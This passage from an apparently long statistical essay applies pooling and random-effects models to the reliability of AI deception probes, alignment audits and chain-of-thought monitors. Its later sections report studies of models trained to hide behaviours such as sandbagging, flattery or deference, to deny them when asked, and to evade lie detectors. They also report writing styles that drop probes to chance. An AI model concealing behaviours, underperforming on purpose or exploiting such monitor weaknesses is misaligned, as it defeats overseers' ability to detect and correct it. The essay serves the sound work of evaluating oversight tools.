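| Accumulators | 34 | 13 |
| Air handling units | 34 | 14 |
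| Chillers | 22 | 3 |
| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 |
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 |

Pooling gave the worse estimate in 75 of the 218 comparisons, about a third. Gribok and colleagues warn that the loss can be particularly severe for a plant with an unusually high failure rate. A safety regulator would most want to find such a plant, which corresponds to the failing probe.

Some of these losses matter less than they appear to. Gribok and colleagues' slides list a plant whose pumps had no failures in either period. Its separate estimate was zero, which matched the later record exactly, so any pooled estimate above zero counted as worse. But no pump has a true failure rate of zero. The slides also report that separate estimates were better for 38 plants in one comparison, and only 13 of those plants had a nonzero failure rate.

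Pooling also corrects false alarms. At another plant on the slides, pumps failed twice in about 55,000 running hours, or 36 failures per million hours, which is six times the average for all plants. Over the next 15 years, the plant's failure rate was 7.4 per million hours. A regulator who relied on the first figure would have judged the plant much less reliable than it proved to be. Similarly, a developer who discards any probe that gives a few bad verdicts would sometimes discard a reliable one.

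*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) works through an example with ten hospitals, using an early pooling formula called the James–Stein estimator. Pooling reduces the hospitals' total expected squared error from 10 to 4.5, but it can't guarantee an improvement for each hospital. For a single hospital, no rule beats the separate estimate at every possible true value, so pooling necessarily increases the error for some hospitals while reducing it for others.

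Results from AI evaluation are similar. Tironi and colleagues used five attempts per question to estimate two measures of a model's success over 60 attempts. On a set of 3,600 science questions, learning a shared distribution reduced the average error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. When there were enough attempts to measure success directly, direct estimates were more accurate in all six comparisons. Pooling was most useful when there was little direct evidence, which is also when a probing method's track record most influences the estimate for a failing probe.

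Partial pooling can pull the estimate for an unusual case too far toward the group mean. Statisticians call this the "Clemente problem", after a batter whose high early average was pulled down too far. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace it to the normal distribution in the standard analysis. With that distribution, every player's estimate moves the same proportion of the way to the group mean, about 79% on the scale they use, however exceptional the player is. Assuming more variation between players doesn't solve the problem, because it weakens the pull on everyone.

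Some models replace the normal distribution with one that makes extreme values more likely. With a double exponential distribution, the pull towards the mean stops growing once a player is far enough away. With the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution, the pull fades as the player gets further from the mean, so an extreme player's estimate eventually approaches their own record. Ordinary players' estimates hardly change. The best of these models also reduced the prediction error on the baseball data by up to 7%, so protecting the exceptional player didn't make the predictions worse overall. An assessor could protect a failing probe's bad score in the same way, or could include a separate group of coin-flippers in the model, as described above.

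Hull and Kolesár advise matching the method to the decision. Pooling is useful for repeated decisions across many units, such as identifying a district's weakest schools, where the goal is to reduce total error. They say ordinary regression is enough to estimate one particular teacher's effect. Choosing which of fifty lightly tested probes to develop further is like identifying the weakest schools. Deciding whether to keep a monitor that just got 5 of 10 cases right is like assessing one teacher, and overestimating the monitor's reliability is the dangerous error. The developer should look at the monitor's own score as well as the pooled estimate, and can settle most of the disagreement between them by running a few hundred more cases on the monitor.

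## What if the variation has to be learned from the same record?

When the assessor has to estimate ρ from the same scores as the mean, one failure both lowers the estimated method-level mean and raises the estimate of how much instances differ. The higher estimate of variation reduces how much the failure lowers the mean, and it widens the range of reliability to expect from the next instance.

Suppose testers have run nine instances of a method on 100 cases each, and each instance got 95 right. A tenth instance then gets 55 of its 100 cases right.

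### Estimating ρ from the spread of the scores

The first nine scores are identical, although luck alone would give scores on 100 cases a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. There is no sign yet that instances differ, so the estimate of ρ is zero. The 900 cases therefore count as 900 trials of a single tool, and the standard error of the mean is 0.7 points.

The tenth result lowers the average score to 0.91 and gives the ten scores a variance of 0.016. The *method of moments* picks the ρ at which the formula for the variance of a score matches the observed variance:

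0.91 × 0.09 × (1 + 99ρ)/100 = 0.016

The solution is ρ ≈ 0.19. Each instance's 100 cases now carry as much information about the mean as about five independent cases. The testers have added 100 cases, but the record's effective size for estimating the mean has dropped from 900 independent cases to 51, and the standard error has risen to 4 points.

To predict the next instance, the assessor needs the two parameters of the beta distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) provides the conversion, a = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ, which gives Beta(3.95, 0.39) here. About 15% of that distribution lies below a reliability of 0.80, and about one instance in forty would be at least as bad as the failing one. Before the failure, the same procedure gave a zero chance of a reliability below 0.80.

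When the numbers of cases are equal, the failure's weight stays at one tenth, so the effect of variation on the weights is easier to see in the other standard model.

### The random-effects model

The random-effects model replaces each score with its log-odds, *y* = log(right/wrong), so 95% becomes 2.94 and 55% becomes 0.20. The model assumes that the instances' true log-odds follow a normal distribution with centre μ and variance τ², and that each observed *y* differs from its true value by a normal error with sampling variance s². *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate of s² as 1/right + 1/wrong, which is 0.21 for the sound instances and 0.04 for the failing one.

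The estimate of μ is a weighted average of the observed log-odds, and each instance has weight

1/(s² + τ²)

If τ² is zero, the weights depend only on s². The failing instance then has 37% of the total weight with only 10% of the cases, because log-odds can be estimated more precisely near 50% than near 95%. The centre, converted back to a reliability, is 0.87. As τ² grows, the differences in s² matter less, and the weights approach one tenth each.

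The commonest way to estimate τ² is a moment formula that the biostatisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986. It starts from the weights w = 1/s² and the weighted sum of squared deviations, Q = Σw(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the weighted average. If instances did not differ, Q would be about k − 1. The excess over that number measures the real variation:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

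For the ten instances, Q is 118 and its expected value is 9, so τ² ≈ (118 − 9)/55.4 ≈ 1.97. The failing instance's weight drops from 37% to 11%, and the centre rises from 0.87 to 0.93.

Röver and colleagues note that if every proportion between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the log-odds would have a standard deviation of 1.81. One bad result among ten has moved the estimate of τ, the standard deviation here, from zero to 1.40, which is more than three quarters of that value.

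### The range to expect of the next instance

A confidence interval for μ describes how well we know the centre. Here it runs from 0.85 to 0.97. A *prediction interval* describes where the true reliability of a new instance is likely to be, so it has to include the variation between instances as well. The usual formula is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of μ and *t* comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten instances *t* is 2.31, slightly more than the familiar 1.96, to allow for the uncertainty in τ². The 95% prediction interval runs from 0.32 to 0.998. Before the failure it ran from 0.93 to 0.96.

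Changing the tenth instance's score shows where the severity of a failure has its effect.

| Tenth instance's score | Estimated τ² | Its weight | Centre | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 10% | 0.950 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| 85% | 0.11 | 16% | 0.940 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 12% | 0.938 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| 55% | 1.97 | 11% | 0.934 | 0.32 to 0.998 |

A very low score on the tenth instance lowers the centre only slightly more than a mediocre score does, because a worse score also raises τ², which reduces the weight that score receives. Nearly all the difference is in the lower end of the prediction interval. An assessor who reports only the centre would describe the last three records as almost the same.

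Evaluators of AI systems have begun to separate results that hold on the datasets they tested from results they expect on a new one. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) use a random-effects model to do this in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They used ten datasets to compare systems that label the emotion in a text. The three best systems without task-specific training scored about one point lower on average than a model trained on the dataset in question, but on single datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. The same three systems clearly beat two models trained on other datasets, but their advantage over one of those models might not extend to new data.

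If the assessor treats the estimates of μ and τ² as exact, the lower end of the interval for the ten instances rises from 0.32 to 0.48. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals that ignored the uncertainty in τ² typically contained the new value less often than they should. The intervals it proposes typically reached 95% coverage once there were more than three studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty in another way. It repeatedly draws a plausible τ², then a plausible μ given that τ², and then a new instance given both.

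### Why one model gives 0.91 and the other 0.93

The beta-binomial figure of 0.91 is the average reliability across instances, while the random-effects figure of 0.93 is the reliability of the median instance. Reliability can't exceed 1, so a method with high but varied reliability has a long tail of bad instances and no matching tail of good ones. The bad instances pull the average below the median.

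Comparing like with like shows that the models disagree more than the two headline figures suggest.

| | Beta-binomial | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) instance | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Average instance | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Chance that the next instance is below 0.80 | 15% | 18% |

Each column treats that model's estimates as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty, as the prediction interval does, raises the 18% to about 21%.

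The typical reliability tells a developer how reliable a new probe will probably be, but a developer who will deploy fifty probes and cares about the total number of wrong verdicts needs the average. A safety case that quotes the typical value, 0.93, as the expected reliability overstates it, because the same model gives an expected reliability of 0.88.

The random-effects model also handles very good instances poorly. A probe that gets 100 of 100 cases right has infinite observed log-odds. Analysts therefore either add half a case to each of the counts of right and wrong verdicts, or model those counts directly and assume a normal distribution only for the true log-odds.

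### How well do ten instances pin down the variation?

The failing instance accounts for 90% of the sum of squared deviations from the average score in this record. If the testers removed it, the estimates of ρ and τ² would both return to zero. Such estimates are fragile, and standard methods give different answers for the same ten scores.

*Maximum likelihood* picks the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. Tironi and colleagues fit their beta distributions this way. For the ten instances, maximum likelihood gives a mean of 0.90, close to the moment estimate, but a ρ of 0.07 instead of 0.19. The chance that the next instance is below 0.80 drops from 15% to 11%. On the log-odds scale, the version of maximum likelihood that statisticians use for variances gives τ² ≈ 0.82 instead of 1.97. The centre stays at 0.93, but the lower end of the prediction interval rises from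 0.32 to 0.60.

The estimates differ because a moment estimate depends only on the total squared deviation, which one distant score increases greatly. Maximum likelihood also accounts for nine scores being close together, which would be unusual for a method whose instances vary widely. Neither calculation is wrong. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) counts more than 25 estimators of ρ. An assessor who chooses among them after seeing the failure can make the next instance look considerably safer or more dangerous.

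Longer tests would not resolve this disagreement, because the number of instances limits what testers can learn about τ. Even if they knew each instance's true log-odds exactly, and those values followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for τ with ten instances would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed standard deviation. With five instances it would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with three from 0.5 to 6.3 times.

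*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit in real data from AI agent leaderboards. It separates the effects of the task, the model and the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. The main dataset has 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks, and the standard deviation between tasks, on the log-odds scale, is 2.41, with a 95% interval from 2.25 to 2.58. But the dataset has only 13 scaffolds, most of which were tested on a single benchmark. The standard deviation between scaffolds is 0.79, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.74.

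That interval is very wide. Suppose a probing method had a typical reliability of 0.95. If the standard deviation between its instances were 0.06, 95% of them would have reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.96. If it were 1.74, the range would be 0.39 to 0.998. Nearly thirty thousand results were not enough to distinguish these two degrees of variation between scaffolds.

A clean record doesn't guarantee that instances are equally reliable either. If one instance in twenty fails badly, a sample of nine will still contain only sound instances 63% of the time, and the estimate of variation will then be zero. Röver and colleagues allowed for real differences between four heart-failure trials whose results looked alike, warning that trials that differ often produce similar-looking data.

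### With two to five instances, the prior decides

A safety team may have only two or three instances of a new method. With three, the *t* in the prediction formula is 12.7, so two instances at 95% and one at 55% give an interval from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. With two, the formula gives no interval because there are no degrees of freedom left.

A Bayesian analysis still produces an answer, because it starts with a prior distribution for τ. But when the record is this short, much of the answer comes from the prior. Röver and colleagues analyzed seven medical examples of two to five studies each. One example had two trials of a drug for children with liver transplants. The data were compatible with anything from no variation to a τ of 10 or 20, and the posterior distribution for τ looked very similar to the prior.

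They recommend a prior that rules out absurd amounts of variation without being precise about the rest. They usually choose a *half-normal* distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, which makes larger values of τ steadily less plausible. Its scale sets how much variation is credible. For log odds ratios, which compare treated with untreated patients, they suggest a scale of 0.5.

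Another example from Röver and colleagues is a closer precedent for reliability, because it also concerns a plain rate rather than a comparison between two groups. In four ulcerative colitis trials, between 6% and 15% of patients on a placebo recovered. Röver and colleagues expected such rates to vary more than treatment effects, because researchers design trials to measure the effects reliably and not the background rates, so they doubled the scale to 1.0. The predicted recovery rate for a new trial was 11%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 34%. The four trials had 363 patients in total, but they provided only as much information about the new trial's rate as about 21 patients would.

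The same paper gives an upper limit on how much a record can be worth to a new study, however many studies the record contains and however large they are. The limit is the variance that a single observation contributes, 1/p + 1/(1 − p), divided by τ². For the ten-instance example, with p = 0.93 and τ² = 1.97, it is about eight. If those estimates are right, the developer would learn no more about a new probe from an unlimited record of other probes than from about eight test cases run on the probe itself.

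The next table shows how the prior's scale affects predictions. The second column gives the range that would contain 95% of instances if the typical reliability were 0.95 and there were no data on τ. The other columns give the chance that the next instance's reliability is below 0.80, first after three instances that each got 95 of 100 right, and then after the ten-instance record, including the failure.

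| Scale of the prior on τ | Range before any data on τ | After three sound instances | After ten, one failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 0.19 to 0.999 | 3.9% | 12% |

The choice of scale changes the predicted risk almost sevenfold with three instances, but by less than half with ten. With a scale of 1.0, the risk was about 0.03% after the nine sound instances, and the failure raised it to 11%. Most of that increase comes from the larger estimate of τ, because the centre hardly moved.

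The scale of the prior matters far more than its exact shape. Röver and colleagues tested both on the four heart-failure trials, which compared an iron treatment with a placebo. The outcome was the ratio of hospitalisations and deaths in the treated group to those in the placebo group, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. With a scale of 0.5, the 95% prediction interval for a new trial ran from 0.23 to 1.75. Halving the scale narrowed the interval to 0.31–1.22, and doubling it widened the interval to 0.15–2.8. A flat prior, which treats all values of τ alike, gave 0.05–10. When they tried six other shapes with the same median, some with much longer tails, the interval barely changed.

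Röver and colleagues advise analysts who have fixed the prior to accept the result, even when the data contributed little to it. They also warn against routinely running many alternative priors, because this can leave readers with several conflicting conclusions. An assessor who is unsure about the scale can express that better with a single prior that mixes several scales.

Past records can show how much variation to expect. Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, fitted one model to 40 published analyses from the German institute that assesses medical treatments, covering 131 studies. The model estimates how τ varies between analyses and predicts its value for the next one. The median prediction was 0.14, and 95% of the predicted values were below 0.46. They recommend erring on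 the high side, because underestimating variation usually does more harm than overestimating it. An assessor could similarly build a prior for deception probes from the measured variation of other AI safety tools. The medical figures would be a poor substitute because they describe differences in treatment effects between clinical trials.

### When the assumed shape changes the answer

Besides setting a prior on τ, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of instances. If instances vary a lot, that assumption can matter more than the data, as nuclear engineers found with equipment failure rates.

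Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, first looked at how often nuclear plants lose their outside power supply, using 23 sources that differed little. The average rate was about one loss every ten years, whether they assumed a gamma or a lognormal distribution. They then looked at digital instrumentation and control equipment, whose failure rates varied so much between sources that many of the confidence intervals did not overlap.

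| Failure rate of digital equipment | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Median | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 95th percentile | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The two averages come from the same data but differ by a factor of twelve. The medians and the 95th percentiles are much closer. Under the lognormal distribution, the average is higher than the 95th percentile because a few hypothetical sources with extremely high failure rates dominate it. Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may be more representative in such cases.

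An earlier analysis of the same equipment had obtained a lognormal average of 0.29. It had used the data to choose the limits of the prior on the spread, and those limits excluded the larger values that the data still allowed. Kelly and Atwood conclude that analysts should not base this prior on the observed data. An assessor would make the same mistake by looking at ten probe scores, deciding that τ is probably between 1 and 2, and then using the same scores to estimate τ.

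A probe's reliability lies between 0 and 1, so its average can't grow without limit as a failure rate's can. The effect still appears on a smaller scale in the ten-instance example, where the average error rate is 9% under the beta distribution and 12% under the normal distribution of log-odds. The median is less sensitive to the distant tail, but a safety case is about that tail, so reporting the median alone doesn't avoid the problem. It is better to report the results under at least two plausible distributions. A third, with heavier tails, is useful if the failure looks too extreme for both the beta and the normal.

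### What one result from a new instance is worth

The estimate of variation also determines how the developer should read the first few results from the next instance. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum studied this in a simpler setting, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In that setting, you empty several bags of marbles and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. Without the earlier bags, that marble would tell you little about the rest of the bag, but having seen them, you would expect the rest to be black too.

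Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed that a two-level model learns to make the same leap. With two colours, it is the beta-binomial model, with each bag as an instance and each marble as a test case. Given ten all-black bags, ten all-white bags and a single black marble from a new bag, the model estimated that 99% of the new bag's marbles were black. The estimate was 75% from a model that had the same starting assumptions but could not learn how uniform the bags were.

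They then gave the model 20 mixed bags, in which between 10% and 40% of the marbles were black. After one black marble from a new bag, the model still predicted that most of its marbles were white. People reason in a similar way. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unknown island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but that a much smaller share was obese. Many explained that skin colour is uniform within a tribe but body weight varies.

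This happens because an instance's own score receives weight n/(n + ν), which equals ρ for a single test case. For the uniform bags, ρ is close to 1, so one marble almost determines the estimate for its bag. For the mixed bags, ρ is about 0.07, so one black marble raises the estimate only from 25% to about 30%.

In the ten-instance example, this changes how the developer should react to an eleventh probe that gets its very first test case wrong.

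| Record so far | Estimated ρ | Estimate for the new probe | After one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine sound instances | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten, one failing (maximum likelihood) | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Ten, one failing (moments) | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Before the failure, the developer would have dismissed the error as bad luck, because the record suggested that all instances were equally good. After the failure, the same error suggests that the new probe may also be bad. The estimate of 0 in the first row is too confident, for the reasons above, but the change is in the right direction. A failure elsewhere makes a new probe's own results more informative and the method's reputation less informative.

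Kemp and colleagues also asked how best to learn whether bags are uniform. They split 64 draws equally among different numbers of uniform bags. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags gave the model very strong evidence that those two were uniform, but little evidence about bags in general. Drawing two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the most evidence about bags in general. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags gave none, because a single marble can't show whether the others in its bag match.

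Similarly, if testers run one case on each of 64 probes, they learn the method's average reliability but nothing about ρ. Verdicts that are right 95% of the time look the same whether every probe errs on 5% of cases or 5% of probes err on all of them. Two cases per probe would be enough to separate these extremes. Milder variation takes more cases per probe to detect, because good probes also make occasional errors.

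Many short tests can still show how much a method's instances vary without showing which ones are bad. In another simulation, Kemp and colleagues drew two marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs were mixed, five were white and five were black. The model's estimate of how mixed the bags were in general became fairly certain, but its estimates for individual bags remained uncertain. A developer who ran only two tests on each of 32 probes could similarly learn how risky the method is, but would still have to test the chosen probe separately.

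## How much do real probes, audits and monitors vary?

Deception probes built with the same method range from near perfect to worse than chance, depending on which lies they have to detect. Audits and monitors also vary by much more than sampling error could explain. But researchers seldom publish the counts of right and wrong verdicts that a hierarchical model needs, so measuring the variation requires converting published results into counts and deciding what to treat as an instance.

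### What the builder of a probe chooses

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which design choices matter. They varied the pair of instructions that tells the model to be honest or deceptive, the facts the model states, the layer the probe reads, and the tokens the probe averages over. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the other three choices together explained less than 6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

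Many of the instructions describe different kinds of deception. One is to tell a pleasant white lie, and another is to make up sources. "Linear deception probes" may therefore be too broad a group to treat as exchangeable.

The 70.6% is a share of the variation, not an estimate of ρ, and could be the same whether the scores ran from 0.98 to 0.99 or from 0.3 to 0.99. It also depends on which alternatives the researchers tried. Seven of their 57 instruction pairs concerned behaviour other than deception, such as jokes and role-play, and including those in the comparison would inflate the figure. The researchers tested every probe on the same validation cases, so the analysis leaves out differences between settings.

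The layer can matter far more than its 2.7% share in that study suggests. In Kumar's stress tests, the probe that fell to chance on unusual writing styles read layer 27 of Gemma 3 27B and averaged 0.485 across eight styles. In a later experiment by Kumar, a probe with the same kind of clean training data read layer 34 and averaged 0.92 on the same styles. Adding styles to the training data raised that only to 0.98 on styles the probe had not seen. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, although Kumar credits the added styles. Both layers scored above 0.99 on clean test data, so a developer looking only at that data would have had little warning.

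### How much the setting matters

Across Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, the probe with default instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 and a standard deviation of 0.165. Sampling error explains little of that spread. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.07, and most of the other datasets are several times larger.

They then asked how much a better choice of probe could help.

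| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen for its average on separate validation cases | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the same dataset. When they picked the winner on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for 16 known types of deception. The probe trained for the matching type beat the default probe on 12 types, but was among the three best on only eight. Matching a probe to the expected type of deception therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the variation.

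The weak scores don't mean that the activations lack the necessary information, since probes trained and tested on parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar gap on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model pick out the patterns in the activations that looked general rather than specific to role-play. Restricting the original probe to those patterns raised the 0.706 score to 0.881, but raised the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

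Kumar tested whether probes transfer between three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, role-played deception, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on the kind it was trained on. Testing each probe on the other two kinds gave six scores for each of the four models. Of these 24 scores, six were above 0.7 and eleven were below 0.5. The lowest was 0.147, which means the probe rated the honest response as more deceptive in 85% of pairs.

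The largest comparison, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, using about 5,000 responses per model. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found the same trend. Its probes were at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

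In Kumar's original stress tests, by contrast, the largest model had the worst probe. An analyst could add model size to a random-effects model as a predictor, but the direction of its effect differs between these studies.

### Turning AUROC into verdicts

Because AUROC measures ranking, these scores need converting before they can go into a beta-binomial model.

A simple conversion assumes that the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow two bell curves of equal width. AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are. The best threshold lies halfway between them, and there the probe's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its detection rate and the share of honest responses it clears, is

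Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

where Φ(z) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. Balanced accuracy equals reliability when a test contains as many honest as deceptive cases. The same assumption gives the detection rate at any chosen false-alarm rate.

| AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 8.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 30% |
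| 0.96 | 0.89 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 98% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 may still miss almost half of all lies if the developer can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred honest responses. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate can matter more than AUROC for high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly.

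Cooney and colleagues report both AUROC and balanced accuracy, so the conversion can be checked. They also trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately failing at mathematics, and deny it when asked. Three of their detectors appear below. The Apollo probe follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The did-you-lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The unrelated-questions classifier uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 questions on other subjects. All the reported figures are medians.

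| Detector | Kind of lie | AUROC | Implied best balanced accuracy | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Prompted | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Prompted | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated questions | Prompted | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Apollo probe | Trained | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Trained | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Trained | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

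The conversion is within two or three points for prompted lies, but it overestimates all three detectors on trained lies, the Apollo probe by 16 points. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses. Those thresholds worked for prompted lies but were badly placed for the trained models. Anyone pooling AUROCs would treat the two probes at 0.75 as equally good, although one was barely better than chance.

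Thresholds can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

### Estimating ρ from a published table

Kumar published enough detail about the original stress tests to estimate ρ roughly. The table gives an AUROC for each of four Gemma 3 models in each of eight writing styles, from pirate talk to formal academic prose. Each AUROC is based on 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses.

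Each combination of model and style counts as one instance, which gives 32 instances with 400 cases each. The scores convert to balanced accuracies between 0.45 and 0.78. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC of 0.862 on pirate talk becomes 0.78. The 32 converted scores have a mean of 0.593 and a variance of 0.0088.

Luck would produce a variance of only about 0.593 × 0.407/400 = 0.0006, so more than 90% of the variance reflects real differences. With these figures, the method-of-moments equation is:

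0.593 × 0.407 × (1 + 399ρ)/400 = 0.0088

The solution is ρ ≈ 0.034. True reliability then has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

This ρ is small because nearly all the instances have similarly poor reliability. Under a beta distribution with this mean and ρ, the next instance has less than a 1% chance of a reliability above 0.80.

The answer changes with the definition of an instance.

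| What counts as an instance | Instances | Mean | ρ | Most that one instance's cases can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in each unusual style | 32 | 0.59 | 0.034 | 29 |
| The same, plus each model on clean text | 36 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Each model, with its eight styles merged | 4 | 0.59 | 0.029 | 34 |
| Each model in each unusual style, reading layer 34 of the largest | 32 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 13 |

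Adding four clean-text scores triples ρ, because those scores are almost perfect and the others are not. An assessor has to decide whether the next probe will be used on clean text and, if so, how common clean text will be, since its share in deployment need not be four settings in 36. Reading another layer of one model also more than doubles ρ.

Merging the styles barely changes ρ, but the estimate then describes how the method would do on another model, averaged over these eight styles. It also rests on only four models. About 70% of the real variance among the 32 instances lies between models, so the table provides less information about a probe on a fifth model than 32 independent instances would. An analyst who fitted the simple model to all 32 would be overconfident about that probe.

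Treating each AUROC as a reliability, without the conversion, would give ρ ≈ 0.063 instead of 0.034. This makes some sense if each test case is a pair of responses and the probe has to identify the deceptive one. On that scale, the mean and standard deviation of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets give ρ ≈ 0.12. The two studies' values of ρ differ by a factor of about two even when measured in the same way, and neither study offers a standard value for deception probes.

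### Alignment audits

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then trained the model not to confess, again in one of two ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

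The agent's overall success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0% depending on its tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat. The best tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

How the researchers trained the target mattered about as much. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over tools, on the easiest group of targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it. A record built only on the easiest group would overstate how much the tools help.

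The agent's success also varied by behaviour. With ordinary chat, it found a secret concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could read summaries of transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. So a poor result on one behaviour is weak evidence about how the same tools will do on another.

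These counts give a rough lower limit on ρ. Here an instance is ordinary chat applied to one behaviour, with 64 runs. The average success rate over all 14 behaviours is 35.5%, so the other twelve must average about 31%. If the agent had found each of those twelve equally often, the variance of the 14 success rates would be 0.028 and ρ would be 0.11. Any differences among the twelve would make ρ higher, and the agent did find flattery reliably but rarely found a bias towards Anthropic researchers. Even at ρ = 0.11, the 64 runs on one behaviour give only about as much information about the average as eight independent runs.

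All 56 targets had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates are detection rates. They don't measure how often an audit would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a single base model for their main results, and they warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

### Monitors that read text

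Cooney and colleagues' fourth detector was a language model that read the transcript, including the chain of thought, and judged whether the other model had lied. Its balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82, well above that of the other three detectors. Part of that lead arose because the researchers tested only on responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) measured how often monitors noticed that something had shifted a model's behaviour. In three settings, the detection rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher when the influence was explicit than when it was implicit. To account for false alarms, the paper also multiplies the detection rate by the share of unshifted cases that the monitor correctly cleared. In the setting with the 11-point gain, the monitor also raised more false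 alarms when the influence was explicit, so this product was almost the same for both kinds of influence, at 0.486 and 0.496.

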